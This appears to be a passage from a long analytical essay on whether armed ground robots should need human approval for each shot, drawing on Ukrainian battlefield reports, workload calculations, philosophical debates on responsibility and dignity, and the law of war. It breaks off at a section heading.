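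Airport security uses a similar method, inserting images of fake weapons into X-rays of luggage. Testing the operator of an armed robot this way is more dangerous. The software must prevent the gun from firing when the operator approves a planted nomination, and a fake attacker must not distract the operator from a real one. Planted cases would be safer in exercises and on quiet shifts, although operators might then guess when they are being tested. An article for War on the Rocks suggests monitoring operators as well as the AI, just as some cars film drivers to check that they are paying attention. A camera can show that an operator is looking at the screen, but not whether they would reject a bad nomination.

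A minimum review time is easier to enforce, because the robot can ignore an approval that comes too soon. Olson and Sarter's finding about time pressure offers some support for a minimum, as does the British view that a delay would probably have saved the Tornado, but neither tested a compulsory wait. On the forest track, a 20-second wait would let the figures come 30 m closer, which is acceptable when they are 400 m away but not if one of them has opened fire. An operator can also spend the 20 seconds just waiting for the button to work, so a minimum time is useful only if the operator has something to find out during it.

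Training has the most evidence behind it, but that evidence is mixed. The West Point results are encouraging, though they don't prove that training was the cause. After 2003, the Army added cases like the two shootdowns to Patriot training and taught crews how to question the system's classifications. Hawley reported in 2017 that similar errors still occurred in tests of new software, especially when events did not go as expected. He has a stake in the matter, since he had been warning about Patriot's automation since 1992, but he also had decades of direct experience with the system. He blames short courses that still relied too much on drills, and a personnel system that moved soldiers on before they became very good at the job. Both would also be problems for robot operators, regardless of how many robots each one has to watch.

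The systems operators practise on also affect their judgement. In *Humans inherit artificial intelligence biases*, which did not involve soldiers, people classified images with the help of a biased AI and then without it. They kept making the AI's errors when they worked without it, and also applied its bias to ambiguous images. An operator who has spent months with a robot that misclassifies folded stretchers as rifles might therefore keep making that mistake after engineers have corrected the software, unless someone also corrects the operator.

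## Do the radio link, the clock and the number of operators allow endorsement?

Operators can question the software only if they are in contact with the robot and have time to look. Many supporters of autonomous fire expect that in a real war jamming will cut the link, attackers will move too fast, and armies will have too few operators for thousands of robots.

### How often robots lose contact

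Ground robots lose contact more easily than aerial drones because hills, buildings and trees come between them and the operator. In Euromaidan Press' *Problem with Ukraine’s 25,000 combat robots isn’t hardware*, Serhii Beskrestnov, an adviser to Ukraine's defence minister, calls communication their most difficult problem. Jorge Rivero, a retired US Marine who used a bomb-disposal robot in Afghanistan in 2013, writes for Modern War Institute that losing line of sight around buildings and ditches was the most common reason his team's missions failed.

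Starlink avoids some of these obstacles because its signal comes from above. But according to *SpaceX Starlink internet isn’t fast enough for Ukraine’s combat robots*, rain, tree canopy and a robot's shaking on rough ground can disrupt the connection. Bidochko reports that the uplink often can't carry continuous video from a combat robot even without enemy interference, and that since mid-2026 Russia has fielded jammers that flood the frequencies Starlink terminals use.

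Poor video is a particular problem for endorsement because a command to fire contains very little data, so it may get through a link too weak to show whether a man is holding a rifle or a spade. A designer could make the robot reject approvals whenever the video falls below a set quality.

Eugene, a company commander in Ukraine's 92nd Assault Brigade, told CEPA, a Washington think tank, about helping another unit guide a robot that carried a casualty. Starlink dropped out every five metres, and the robot took two and a half hours to travel 1.7 km. That works out at about 340 interruptions, or one every 26 seconds. Eugene thought 95 out of 100 such missions would fail.

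This is one man's account of one trip, and the success rates that units report don't separate radio link failures from other causes. NC-13, the 3rd Assault Brigade's robot strike unit, told Washington Monthly (2026) that 75 percent of its robots reach their targets and complete their missions. An officer quoted by the Lowy Institute said that in some conditions robots fail to arrive four times out of five, but he blamed Russian drones and rough terrain.

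Russia tested the Uran-9, a robot with a 30 mm cannon, in combat in Syria. A.P. Anisimov, a researcher at a Russian Defence Ministry institute, presented the results at a conference in 2018. According to Defence Blog's *Syrian combat trials expose flaws in Russia’s unmanned mini-tank*, operators lost control of the robot for up to a minute 17 times and for up to an hour and a half twice. Among low-rise buildings, they could control it from only 300–500 m away. The American Foreign Policy Council says the range fell by up to nine-tenths.

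These figures show that the length of an outage matters more than the number of outages. In total, the 17 short losses lasted at most 17 minutes, while the two long ones could have lasted three hours. We can't calculate a failure rate without the number of hours the robot operated.

The Uran-9 also had faults that a better link would not have fixed. It could fire only when stationary, and its cannon was delayed six times and failed completely once. Overt Defense's *Russia’s Killer UGV “Not Able to Perform the Assigned Tasks”* (2019) reports "significant delays" after fire commands, which made it hard to hit targets that appeared briefly. The trials are good evidence against the Uran-9, but Russia used what it learned in later robots such as the Kuryer, according to The Insider. Ukrainian units also now have kinds of link that the Uran-9 lacked.

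### What cables and relays changed

An enemy can't jam a fibre-optic cable, and a cable works even when a building stands between the operator and the robot. Ukraine's defence technology incubator, Brave1, tested seven ground robots with cables in spring 2025, according to Euromaidan Press' *TWZ* (2025). The cables caught on rocks and plants. Brave1 considered them less suitable for supply runs, in which robots go back and forth along the same route. It was developing the cables for explosive robots and dangerous combat missions.

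A cable should work well for a gun that stays in one place, since the gun drags it only on the way there and back. But RAND's *Robots Just Captured a Russian Position in Ukraine* (2026) points out that a blast or shrapnel can cut the cable and that its length limits how far the robot can go.

Relays extend the range of radio. Eugene's unit uses a mesh network, in which each radio passes on messages for the others. Its usual range is about 7 km, and a small aircraft with a transmitter can extend that to 30 km. One of the unit's robots has 16 connection points and switches automatically to the best link. Bidochko says many designers built early robots for a range of only 2 to 5 km. Routes through the most dangerous zone are now 15 to 20 km long.

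Small Wars Journal (2025) reports that frontline units also run several kinds of link at once, such as mesh, Starlink and mobile-phone networks. If two links each failed 10 percent of the time for unrelated reasons, both would be down together only 1 percent of the time, or 36 seconds an hour instead of six minutes. The real gain is probably smaller because some causes affect both links. Wet trees can weaken both satellite and radio signals, and one explosion can destroy both antennas.

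Friendly forces cause outages too. *As UGV adoption soars, Ukraine must write the playbook* (Euromaidan Press) reports soldiers' complaints that the radio controls of some foreign-made robots stopped working when a friendly drone flew nearby. Units also have to add Starlink terminals to their robots themselves. They need many replacements because Ukraine loses about 300 terminals a month, according to *Tactical Communication Survivability in the Hyper-Lethal Battlespace* (Turner, 2026).

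### How much time there is

The time available for endorsement depends mostly on what is approaching and how far away it is when someone notices it. The table is based on a first sighting at 400 m, as on the forest track, and a 20-second review.

| What approaches | Speed | Time to cover 400 m | Room for approval |
|---|---|---|---|
| People walking | 1.5 m/s | 267 s | A review and a radio call to a neighbouring unit |
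| People running | 5 m/s | 80 s | A review and a second look |
| Vehicle | 15 m/s | 27 s | One review, with about 7 s left |
| Attack drone | 28 m/s | 14 s | A snap approval, if someone is already watching |
| Rocket-propelled grenade | 250 m/s | 1.6 s | None |

These times are upper limits, because an attacker can harm the robot without reaching it. An operator who wants to decide before the three walkers come within 150 m has 167 seconds instead of 267. That is still enough for the one-minute call to the neighbouring unit and several reviews. An outage of up to a minute, like most of those in Syria, would use up only part of this time. With a vehicle, the same outage could last longer than the whole approach.

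Earlier warning can help as much as faster approval. The robot that held a position for 45 days had drones overhead to provide it. If a drone spots a vehicle 2 km away, the operator has 133 seconds instead of 27. But in a dense wood, leaves may block the drone's view, and the robot's own camera may not detect anyone until they are 50 m away, a distance a runner would cover in ten seconds.

Many tasks that armies give to armed robots are slow. Washington Monthly describes NC-13 sending three explosive robots towards a Russian bunker on a drive of more than five hours. The crew had all night to study the target. Guarding a track or covering a minefield also usually leaves time for approval, because people on foot approach slowly and the operator is not in danger while deciding.

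Waiting also gives the enemy time to hit the robot, though. Turner writes that an enemy in Ukraine can strike a target as little as three minutes after detecting it. A robot that has just fired may therefore have to move soon, and its operator has to decide on a second burst before then. Three minutes is enough for nine 20-second reviews, but not for a long discussion with headquarters.

Attack drones are a harder case. Captain Yabchanka, a Ukrainian robot commander, told Janes that he wanted a moving defence with autonomy against first-person-view drones, which a pilot steers through an onboard camera. One operator might approve a shot at a single drone in 14 seconds, but would probably be too slow if three arrived together. Active protection systems already fire at rockets by themselves.

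### How many robots one person can endorse for

Suppose each robot sends its operator 12 nominations an hour, and each nomination takes 20 seconds to review. An operator with ten robots receives 120 nominations an hour, which take 2,400 seconds to review, so the operator is busy 67 percent of the time.

That sounds manageable, but nominations don't arrive at even intervals. If they arrive at random and review times also vary randomly around the 20-second average (exponentially, in the standard model), the average time from nomination to decision is:

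**review time ÷ (1 − share of time busy)**

With ten robots, the delay is 20 ÷ (1 − 0.67), or about 60 seconds. Each further robot lengthens it by more than the one before.

| Robots | Operator busy | Average wait plus review | Decisions that take more than 267 s |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 33% | 30 s | about 0.01% |
| 10 | 67% | 60 s | about 1% |
| 12 | 80% | 100 s | about 7% |
| 14 | 93% | 300 s | about 41% |
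| 15 | 100% | Grows without limit | Nearly all, in the long run |

Even with ten robots, about one or two nominations an hour would wait so long for review that people walking from 400 m would reach the robot first. For vehicles, nearly two-thirds of decisions would come too late. The model underestimates these delays, because an enemy attack can make many robots nominate targets at once. If all ten nominated targets simultaneously, the operator would finish the last review after about 200 seconds, when people walking from 400 m would be 100 m from the last robot.

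An overloaded operator can shorten the queue by looking less carefully. With ten robots, cutting each review to 10 seconds would reduce the average delay from 60 seconds to 15. But rushing leads a careful operator to start trusting the robots instead of checking their requests, and the approval log wouldn't reveal the change. If a proper review takes a full minute, one operator can't keep up with five robots. With three, the operator would be busy 60 percent of the time and the average decision would take 150 seconds, including time in the queue.

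Operators can also share a queue. In the same model, two operators who together cover twenty robots take an average of 36 seconds per decision, compared with 60 seconds if each covers ten separately. But neither would know the ground around all twenty robots, or have watched a particular group of figures since they appeared.

Real crews are far from these ratios. NC-13 used a commander, three operators and a navigator for its three explosive robots. In Eugene's unit, one soldier drives the robot while another navigates. Bidochko writes that each additional drone generally requires another operator. Units also have planners, communications specialists and repair crews. The Transatlantic Dialogue Center's *Ukraine's 'Future Force' Interview Series* (2026) concludes that ground robots change the kinds of people an army needs rather than reducing the number.

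Driving keeps most of these operators busy. Washington Monthly reported that after five hours all three were concentrating on their joysticks, with nothing to shoot at. Software that drives the robot could therefore free an operator to endorse shots for several robots without changing the release criterion. UNIAN reports that the autonomous 20 km drive let operators pay more attention to mines and enemy drones. A robot parked beside a track needs no driver until it moves.

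Keeping watch with ten robots around the clock in eight-hour shifts takes 30 people if each robot has its own operator, but only three if one operator covers all ten. An army short of soldiers will want to use one operator for all ten, and the calculation suggests that it could in quiet sectors where attackers would approach slowly, as long as a second operator is ready to take over half the robots when an attack begins.

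### What the robot does without contact

Somebody has to decide in advance what a robot does when it loses contact with its operator. Beskrestnov says that current robots either stop or go out of control. A designer could choose among four planned responses for an armed robot.

The robot can hold fire while the link is down. This protects villagers, friendly patrols and people who surrender, at least from that robot, and adds little risk if the outage is short. Walkers who were 150 m away when the link failed would still be 60 m away after a minute. But the enemy can choose when the outage happens. Infiltrators who know that jamming stops the robot from firing will jam the link just before they attack, and may steal the gun.

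A robot that loses contact can withdraw, perhaps only to the last place where it had a signal. Bidochko lists the ability to continue or return after losing contact among the current priorities for Ukrainian developers. At 15 km/h, a robot could outpace people on foot. Withdrawing would save the robot and its weapon without anyone being shot, but it would leave a gap in the line, and a moving robot is easier to spot. In Syria, 17 of the 19 losses of control ended within a minute, so a robot that held its fire and waited a minute before withdrawing would have stayed in place in those 17 cases.

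If the operator had designated a target before the link dropped, the robot could finish that attack. This option suits a bunker or a vehicle. The designation of a person on foot in a wood should expire within seconds, so the option does not help the robot keep track of that person through a long outage.

Finally, the robot can switch to a specified target set. This keeps the position defended and gives the enemy less reason to jam the link. But the commander must be willing to let the robot attack anything in the set at any time that night, since nobody can know when the link will fail. A Uran-9 that made this switch as soon as it lost contact would have gone over to autonomous fire 19 times during its trials. On some robots, a friendly drone passing overhead could also trigger the switch.

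An enemy might cause the switch when villagers are on the track, so that the robot kills them and its owners get the blame. An army that uses this fallback anyway should limit the target set to objects such as armoured vehicles or incoming drones, and should use it only where it would have accepted the same set with no operator from the start. For a robot watching a path that civilians and friendly patrols use, holding fire briefly and then withdrawing is much easier to justify. The soldiers behind it then need another way to cover the gap, such as a second robot or mines.

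### Is autonomy unavoidable?

Some Ukrainian developers hope that autonomous machines will make jamming and lost Starlink signals irrelevant within a few years, according to *SpaceX Starlink internet isn't fast enough for Ukraine's combat robots*. So far, though, robots have fought under remote control, even in the most heavily jammed war yet. In summer 2025, NC-13 used aerial drones and ground robots to force Russian soldiers out of a dugout with almost no infantry support. NC-13 also controlled the machine-gun robot in the 45-day defence by radio from two and a half miles away. People also manually controlled the robots in an attack near Lyptsi in December 2024, according to a CSIS finding cited by The Decoder.

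The 45 days are a weaker test of jamming than they first appear. According to LBC, NC-13's commander told the Telegraph that the Russians never realised a robot was there, so they had no reason to jam it in particular. Units also publicise their successes more than the nights when they lost the video feed. Bidochko thinks that fast-moving assaults will need better links and more autonomy than supply runs, where robots perform best.

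Armies' responses to failed links are more informative. Ukraine added cables, relays and extra channels. Euromaidan Press' *Russia’s ground drones lost Starlink* reports that Russian units that lost Starlink fell back on handheld consoles, and that the operators had to stay close to the robots. This endangered the operators and removed much of the benefit of having a robot, which gives Russia a strong reason to develop autonomy. It still chose exposed operators over robots that fire by themselves, perhaps only because it had no such robots ready.

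Autonomous firing also wouldn't solve many of the problems that stop robots. On the night Washington Monthly visited, NC-13 lost all three explosive robots a few kilometres from the bunker. A Russian drone hit two of them, and the explosion destroyed the third. The video had worked until then. Software that chose its own ground targets would have made no difference, but a robot that could shoot down the drone might have saved them.

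The case for taking the person out of the decision is also strongest against drones. An operator has only seconds to respond, several drones can come at once, and the target is a machine. The bullets still land somewhere, so the robot would need limits on the directions in which it may fire. Using the gun this way against drones does not require letting it decide by itself whether to fire at three people walking along a track, who take more than four minutes to arrive.

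## Who answers for the shot, and does it matter that a person chose it?

People raise two moral objections to letting a robot decide to fire when the target is a person rather than a machine such as a drone. One is that there may be nobody to fairly blame for a wrongful killing. The other is that a robot should not kill someone unless a person decided on that death. These objections are separate. A general could accept the blame in advance for everything a robot does, but no human would have decided on the particular man it shot. An operator could also pick every target personally but rely on false information that nobody could have checked, which would leave it unclear whom to blame.

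### Sparrow's responsibility gap

The best-known version of the first objection comes from Sparrow (2007), in *Killer Robots*. He imagines an aircraft with sophisticated AI that deliberately bombs soldiers who have laid down their weapons and clearly want to surrender. The machine has made no mistake. It has its own reason for killing them, perhaps that guarding prisoners would cost too much. A human who did this would face a war-crimes charge, but Sparrow argues that nobody could fairly face one here:

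1. An army may use a weapon only if someone can fairly answer for the deaths it causes.
2. The programmers can't, if they warned that the machine might attack the wrong targets, or if it has since learned from experience to make choices they could not predict. Parents are in a similar position once their children have left home.
3. The commander can't, because orders influence such a machine but don't determine what it does.
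4. The machine can't, because blame makes sense only for something that people could punish, and punishment requires the ability to suffer.
5. It is therefore wrong to use such machines in war.

Sparrow bases the first premise on respect. He argues that killing enemies without anyone answering for it treats them "like vermin", and that their relatives are entitled to know who was responsible and why. Responsibility also matters for a practical reason, since nobody can prosecute a war crime without a culprit. Sparrow accepts that some deaths in war are accidents for which nobody is to blame, but he objects to weapons that typically cause such deaths.

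A machine that could suffer would meet the fourth premise's condition for punishment. But then its destruction would matter as much as a soldier's death, so sending it to war would no longer spare anyone.

The third premise is the most disputed. Sparrow agrees that an officer who orders artillery fire answers for shells that land in the wrong place. He thinks a machine that chooses its own targets is more like a child soldier, who is independent enough to escape a commander's control but too immature to bear the blame. An army could still punish the officer who deployed the machine, but Sparrow thinks that would be unjust.

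The argument doesn't apply to any armed ground robot in use today. Sparrow himself says existing autonomous weapons are still comparable to other long-range weapons that can go astray. A robot with "armed people" as its target set may shoot a surrendering man because its order covers him, not because it has weighed the burden of taking prisoners. A robot that kept learning during its mission would come closer to Sparrow's case. Article 36's proposed ban on weapons that change their own target profiles would rule out some such robots.

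Human approval doesn't always settle who is responsible either. Sparrow discusses fighter pilots who rely on software to mark aircraft as friendly or hostile, and asks whether a pilot is to blame if the marking is wrong. The same question arises for a robot's operator who approves a shot after seeing an on-screen box labelled "rifle".

### Commanders and tolerable risk

Simpson and Müller (2016), in *Just War and Robots' Killings*, reject the comparison with child soldiers. Joseph Kony's Lord's Resistance Army abducted and armed children in central Africa, and nobody doubts that Kony and his lieutenants are responsible for the killings that followed. It is negligent to give a deadly task to someone who isn't competent to do it, just as it is to hand a learner the car keys and walk away. A commander who releases an unfit robot is to blame for the same reason.

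That is convincing when the commander knew, or should have known, that the robot was unfit. It is less convincing when the robot passed demanding tests and then failed in a way nobody expected. Simpson and Müller accept that nobody might be to blame for some of these deaths, but think this can be permissible.

They explain why with the example of a bridge. If someone drives a 7-ton truck over a bridge with a 5-ton limit and it collapses, the driver is responsible. If the builder put too much sand in the concrete, the builder is responsible. But if the bridge falls in a flood expected once in 300 years, and making it stronger would have wasted money needed elsewhere, nobody is. Their term for how reliable a system must be is its "tolerance level." For an armed robot, that level might allow one attack on a non-combatant for every 100 on combatants. If the level was justified and everyone did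 their job, the non-combatant's death would still be tragic, but nobody would be to blame.

Simpson and Müller set two conditions for such a level. The robots must expose the other side's non-combatants to a lower risk of unjust death than an all-human force would, and that risk must be as low as technology allows. They compare this to a dam above a valley that often floods. The dam creates a new danger, because it could burst, but the villagers still benefit if their overall risk of drowning falls.

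A lower death toll is not enough for them. Suppose 20 million people each face a 1 in 500,000 risk of dying, so 40 deaths are expected. One policy cuts the risk to 1 in 19 million for 19 million people but raises it to 1 in 100,000 for the other million. Expected deaths fall to 11, but to protect the 19 million, the policy makes the other million five times as likely to die.

An army could make the same kind of trade-off with robots. If it replaced infantry with robots on 20 forest tracks, it might kill fewer villagers in total but more on the track that villagers use most. By Simpson and Müller's reasoning, it should not put a robot on that track. The comparison must also include the number of robots. If each robot halves the risk on its track, but robots are so cheap that the army guards three times as many tracks, the total risk to villagers rises by half.

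Their second condition also seems to favour teleoperation in many places. A teleoperated robot also keeps soldiers out of danger, so achieving the lowest risk requires an operator wherever the operator's approval makes wrongful deaths less likely. They sum up their position as "Regulate; don't ban", and their own examples of acceptable autonomous targets are armoured vehicles and artillery, whose distinctive shapes and heat patterns make them much easier to identify than people on a track.

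### Tracking and tracing

Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018), in *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*, ask what would make it fair to hold a person responsible for what a machine does. They don't think having a person in the loop is enough, because that person may lack the information to decide or may just press a button whenever a light goes on. They propose two necessary conditions for meaningful human control.

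The first condition is *tracking*. The system must respond to the relevant moral reasons of the people who design and use it, and to the facts those reasons depend on. If the facts were different in a way that mattered morally, the system would have to behave differently. Their example is software that seemed to tell wolves from huskies but was detecting snow in the background, so it would have labelled a husky in the snow a wolf. A robot could likewise shoot 100 armed infiltrators correctly and still fail this condition, if it would also have shot them had they raised their hands.

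The second is *tracing*. At least one person involved in designing or using the system must understand what it can do and that others may rightly blame them for its effects. This person doesn't have to be present when the gun fires. Similarly, a drunk driver may be unable to control the car when it crashes, but the blame traces back to the decision to drink before driving.

Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven therefore take a position between Peter Asaro's and Roorda's. Asaro, a philosopher of technology, requires a human operator to make a "near-time decision" to start each attack. Roorda argues that commanders keep enough control if they follow NATO's targeting procedures beforehand. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven agree with Roorda that commanders can exercise control in advance, but doubt that today's commanders understand autonomous weapons well enough to do it.

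They also describe a responsibility gap that can arise even if the machine isn't unusually independent. On the forest track, the programmers might know the software confuses folded stretchers with rifles at 150 m, but assume avoiding such mistakes is the commander's job. The commander might accept that job but believe the software is reliable. Neither then meets both parts of the tracing condition. This is more likely to happen soon than Sparrow's case and is easier to prevent, because an army could require one named officer to read the test results, explain the robot's known errors and sign for its use.

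An attack can meet both conditions and still be wrong. If a commander wants no prisoners and knowingly sends out a robot that can't recognise surrender, he is in full control of it and it is clear whom to blame, but he has still committed a crime.

### A wrongful shot under each criterion

Suppose the leading figure on the forest track is an enemy fighter who tries to surrender, and the robot kills him. The table shows how this could happen under each criterion.

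| Criterion | What went wrong | Who decided what | What they could have foreseen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Per-shot endorsement | A branch hid his hands on the screen | Operator approved the burst; commander set the operator's workload; maker chose the camera | Operator: that his hands might be up, given time for another look. Commander: rushed reviews. Maker: poor images at that range |
| Human designation | The link failed after the operator marked him, and he surrendered before the robot had a clear shot | Operator chose him; designer and commander settled how long a mark lasts | Operator: that the link might fail. Designer and commander: that a person can surrender within seconds |
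| Specified target set | He still had a rifle on his shoulder, so he matched "armed people" | Commander chose the class, place and hours; maker built the profile | Both: that a man with his hands up could still match |
| Pre-programmed ROE | He took the rifle off his shoulder to lay it down, and the software classed this as aiming | Staff wrote the rule; programmers turned it into conditions; commander activated the robot | All of them, if anyone had tested the software on people putting down weapons |

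Blame is easiest to assign under the target set, although the commander acted hours before the shot, because the mistake was in the order itself and a few minutes' thought would have revealed it. Under designation, most of the blame belongs to whoever allowed a mark on a person to stay active after the link was lost, unless the operator could set a time limit and chose a long one.

Blame is hardest to assign under pre-programmed ROE, because each person contributed only part of the decision and a rule such as "Return fire if someone aims at you" is reasonable. If the robot kills someone who was laying down a rifle, and nobody had tested whether the software could distinguish that from aiming, whoever approved the robot for use was negligent. If the software got 999 out of 1,000 such cases right, this may be one of the deaths for which Simpson and Müller think nobody is to blame.

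Under endorsement, an identifiable operator has always approved the shot. Whether the operator deserves blame for it depends on what the screen showed and how long they had to look at it.

### When the operator absorbs the blame

*Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) describes how such an operator can take the blame when an automated system fails, despite having had limited control over it. This protects the reputation of the technology, much as a car's crumple zone protects the driver by absorbing the force of a crash.

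Her cases are civilian. In the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant, a valve stuck open and cooling water drained away. The control room had no direct gauge for the water level. The operators thought there was too much water and shut off pumps that were still supplying it. Early headlines blamed human error. In 2009, ice blocked the airspeed sensors on Air France Flight 447 and the autopilot disconnected. The pilots responded wrongly, and all 228 people on board died. News reports focused on the pilots, although Airbus already knew about the icing problem and had begun replacing the sensors on other aircraft.

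Soon after a self-driving Uber killed a pedestrian in Arizona in 2018, the local police chief suggested that Uber was probably not at fault and that the safety driver might face charges. Investigators later found that the software had failed to recognise the pedestrian properly, and that the car's built-in automatic braking was disabled while Uber's software was driving.

The people in these cases did make mistakes, and Elish is writing about public blame rather than legal liability. She also gives a counterexample in which the press blamed the computer after a radiation therapy machine, the Therac-25, gave patients massive overdoses. The technicians could not have seen the fault, and investigators had traced it to the manufacturer before the accidents became widely known.

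An operator who endorses shots for ten robots could easily become a crumple zone. After a fatal mistake in a busy hour, the log would record who approved the shot, but not who decided that one person could watch ten robots. This danger is the opposite of Sparrow's, because the operator would be blamed but had too little control to deserve all of the blame. Court-martialing operators for wrongful deaths, as Paul Scharre suggests, would make them more careful only if they had enough time and information to refuse a shot.

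A veto window makes this worse. Elish notes that regulators treat an autopilot as working correctly if it gives the pilot the specified time to take over. By that standard, a robot that allowed ten seconds for a veto and then shot a villager would have worked correctly, and only the operator would be at fault.

An army could reduce the problem by recording, with each approval, how many other nominations were waiting, how good the image was and who had set the workload. The British inquiry into the Tornado shootdown also looked at the whole system, including the crew's decision to fire.

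### A human decision about this person

The second objection applies even when the target is lawful and everyone agrees who is responsible. Heyns (2017), in *Autonomous weapons in armed conflict and the right to a dignified life*, argues that asking whether machines can follow the laws of war is not enough. He thinks the right to dignity is also at stake because computers might determine who lives or dies.

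In *On banning autonomous weapon systems*, Asaro (2012) argues for a ban based on human rights and humanitarian principles. He says soldiers and states have a duty not to let a machine start using lethal force on its own. Kahn (2022) quotes him as writing that "we cannot accept an automated system making the decision to take a human life". Human Rights Watch shares Article 36's objection to reducing people to data points, and adds that a machine can't understand the value of a life because it isn't alive.

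Amanda Sharkey (2018) reviews the arguments and shows that "dignity" can mean several things in this debate. A human decision clearly adds the possibility of mercy. For example, a person could choose to spare the frightened teenager, which Arkin's governor would have no discretion to do.

In other versions of the argument, some critics claim that anyone who kills in war must suffer psychologically and risk their own life. *The Concept of “The Human” in the Critique of Autonomous Weapons* (Heller, 2023) challenges this claim, along with other objections that rest on machines not being human. If personal risk were necessary, teleoperation would be wrong too, because an operator 20 km from the robot faces very little risk from its target.

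An operator may also formally endorse a shot while barely considering the person targeted. The operator may approve it after a brief look at a pale shape, much as officers reportedly took seconds to approve the names Lavender generated. Anyone who values dignity for the reasons Heyns and Asaro give should object to these approvals as well.

### The test of artillery and mines

Artillery crews often kill people they never saw or singled out. If every victim is entitled to a human decision about them in particular, then shelling a wood is wrong even when everyone in it is an enemy soldier, yet few opponents of autonomous weapons want to ban artillery.

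Asaro's requirement of a "near-time decision" for each attack offers one way to resolve this problem, because the gunners decide to attack this place now, even if they don't know who is there. But a commander who fires a shell whose submunitions search a 150 m circle for a few seconds has also made a near-time decision, so the requirement weakens the objection to some target sets. It still rules out leaving a robot on a track for six hours to shoot whoever comes.

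Sparrow takes a harder line on anti-personnel mines, which he thinks are wrong partly because nobody takes responsibility for deciding who dies. Many governments also reject these mines, as the 1997 treaty banning them shows, though not necessarily for his reason. His position is consistent, but it doesn't settle the case of artillery.

Sparrow (2016), in *Robots and respect*, develops the argument from respect for enemy combatants. A reply in the same journal, *Robots and Respect* (2016), summarises his view as the claim that autonomous weapons fail to convey respect or even convey disrespect, and argues that the same is true of weapons armies already accept. Someone who sees a difference could answer that a shell doesn't sort people, whereas a robot examines someone and classifies him as a thing to shoot. That does sound worse, but the sorting might also save a villager standing beside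 a soldier, and the villager would have good reason to prefer the robot to a shell.

Simpson and Müller expect the feeling of disrespect to fade as robots become familiar, as they think it did with artillery. They may be right, but people can get used to things that are wrong, so the loss of that feeling wouldn't show that using the robots is morally acceptable.

The comparison matters in practice because an army that can't use a robot may use artillery instead. If it shells the forest track every time a sensor detects movement, it will kill villagers whom a good robot might not have shot, and nobody will have decided about them individually either.

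### Sparing soldiers and civilians

In 2010, the philosopher Bradley Strawser argued for a duty to use uncrewed aircraft when they can carry out a justified mission as well as crewed ones, because commanders should not expose their own people to unnecessary risk. The argument also applies to a robot that replaces two soldiers in a listening post. But a teleoperated robot would keep those soldiers out of danger too, and the same objection applies to Arkin's argument about robots that can wait. The duty therefore supports autonomous fire only where requiring human endorsement would leave someone in danger, such as the troops behind a robot that stops firing when its link fails.

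Strawser didn't think the duty settled the case for autonomy. With Duncan Purves and Ryan Jenkins, he argued against fully autonomous weapons on the grounds that nobody can reduce moral reasoning to code and that machines can't act for the right reasons. *No Such Thing as Killer Robots* rejects this argument along with Sparrow's.

*The Moral Case for the Development of Autonomous Weapon Systems* (Blog of the APA, 2022) argues that if autonomous weapons could reliably obey the laws of war, fewer people would have to make life-and-death decisions, and fewer would suffer psychological harm or guilt. Teleoperation doesn't provide this benefit, because pilots who operate drones from Nevada still make those decisions. The essay predicts that responsibility for mistakes would be spread among operators, contractors and others, depending on the case. That would be kinder to the young soldiers who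 now bear much of the moral burden, but if each person feels only slightly responsible, perhaps nobody will have a strong reason to prevent the next mistake.

*Crimes of Dispassion* makes the related objection that autonomous weapons dehumanise their users as well as their targets, and that routine and official authorisation further weaken moral restraint. Requiring a person to press a button isn't a complete remedy, because approving 120 nominations an hour can become routine too.

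Arkin bases his case for autonomous robots on the number of lives lost. He thinks armies are justified in using them if they would kill fewer people than human soldiers do. Simpson and Müller partly agree, but they don't let an army protect its soldiers by increasing the risk to civilians on the other side. Suppose autonomous fire on the track would save two soldiers a year but kill one more villager. On their view, the army may not use it, even though fewer people would die overall.

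### What a perfect classifier would change

Suppose software could always tell whether someone is a lawful target, even if they were surrendering or wounded. If armies used it to limit what their robots could attack, the fear of mistaken shots would disappear, and so would most of the tracking problem. Commanders could predict what their robots would do and could fairly answer for it. A machine could still recognise that Sparrow's soldiers were surrendering and kill them anyway, but only if it had a kind of independence that better recognition doesn't create.

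Almost perfect software could make the moral crumple zone worse, because an operator who had grown used to approving everything would take the blame for its rare mistakes.

The dignity argument would remain, because it does not depend on mistakes. Opponents who expect the technology to improve therefore have a reason to put dignity ahead of other objections, as *Prohibiting Autonomous Weapons* does.

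If an operator had to approve the perfect software's nominations, the army's own soldiers would bear the risk that the operator might hesitate, or the link might fail, while real attackers approached. Villagers would not be endangered, because the software would never nominate one. The dignity of enemy fighters would therefore conflict directly with the duty to spare one's own troops.

On the forest track, the software might establish that the leading figure is an enemy soldier who has not surrendered and may lawfully be shot. If the link is working and the man is still 400 m away, there is little harm in asking an operator, who might use a loudspeaker to invite him to surrender. If the link is down and he is 20 m from a dugout full of sleeping soldiers, insisting on a human decision could get several of them killed.

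## What law and policy require

No rule in the law of war expressly requires a person to approve each shot. The law does require people to make certain judgements before an attack, but lawyers disagree about how early people may make them. Governments add their own policies, which are sometimes stricter than the law but much easier to change.

### Three duties before an attack

Existing law applies to autonomous weapons (News, *Why is the world struggling to regulate 'killer robots'?*, 2026). Most of the relevant rules are in Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions, a 1977 treaty. The United States and Israel never joined it, but both accept its basic rules on attacks as customary law, which binds every state.

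The rule of *distinction* allows attacks only on fighters, on military objects, and on civilians while they take a direct part in the fighting. Soldiers who doubt whether someone is a civilian must treat that person as one, but the treaty doesn't specify how much doubt triggers this duty. No reasonable soldier would shoot someone because the robot flagged them on the village road, where about half of its flags were wrong. At the front-line position nearly all of its flags were right, so the same robot could be lawful there and unlawful on the road.

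A related rule protects anyone whom the attacker recognises, or in the circumstances should recognise, as *hors de combat*. Because of the word "should", a commander could hardly excuse a robot's killing of a surrendering man by saying that it had no software for detecting raised hands.

*Proportionality* forbids an attack if the expected harm to civilians would be excessive compared with the concrete and direct military advantage. The law sets no ratio between the two, and no treaty specifies how to choose a number such as the necessity rating in Arkin's simulation.

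Attackers must also take *precautions*. They have to do everything feasible to verify the target, choose weapons and tactics that reduce civilian harm, and call off an attack if it becomes apparent that the target is protected or that the harm would be excessive.

The duty to choose the less harmful weapon may require human endorsement even where no other rule does. On the forest track, three people on foot take more than four minutes to arrive, so a commander with a working link could easily have an operator look at them before the robot fires. If this check would make a wrongful death less likely without endangering the position, letting the robot fire by itself would be hard to defend.

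### What counts as one attack

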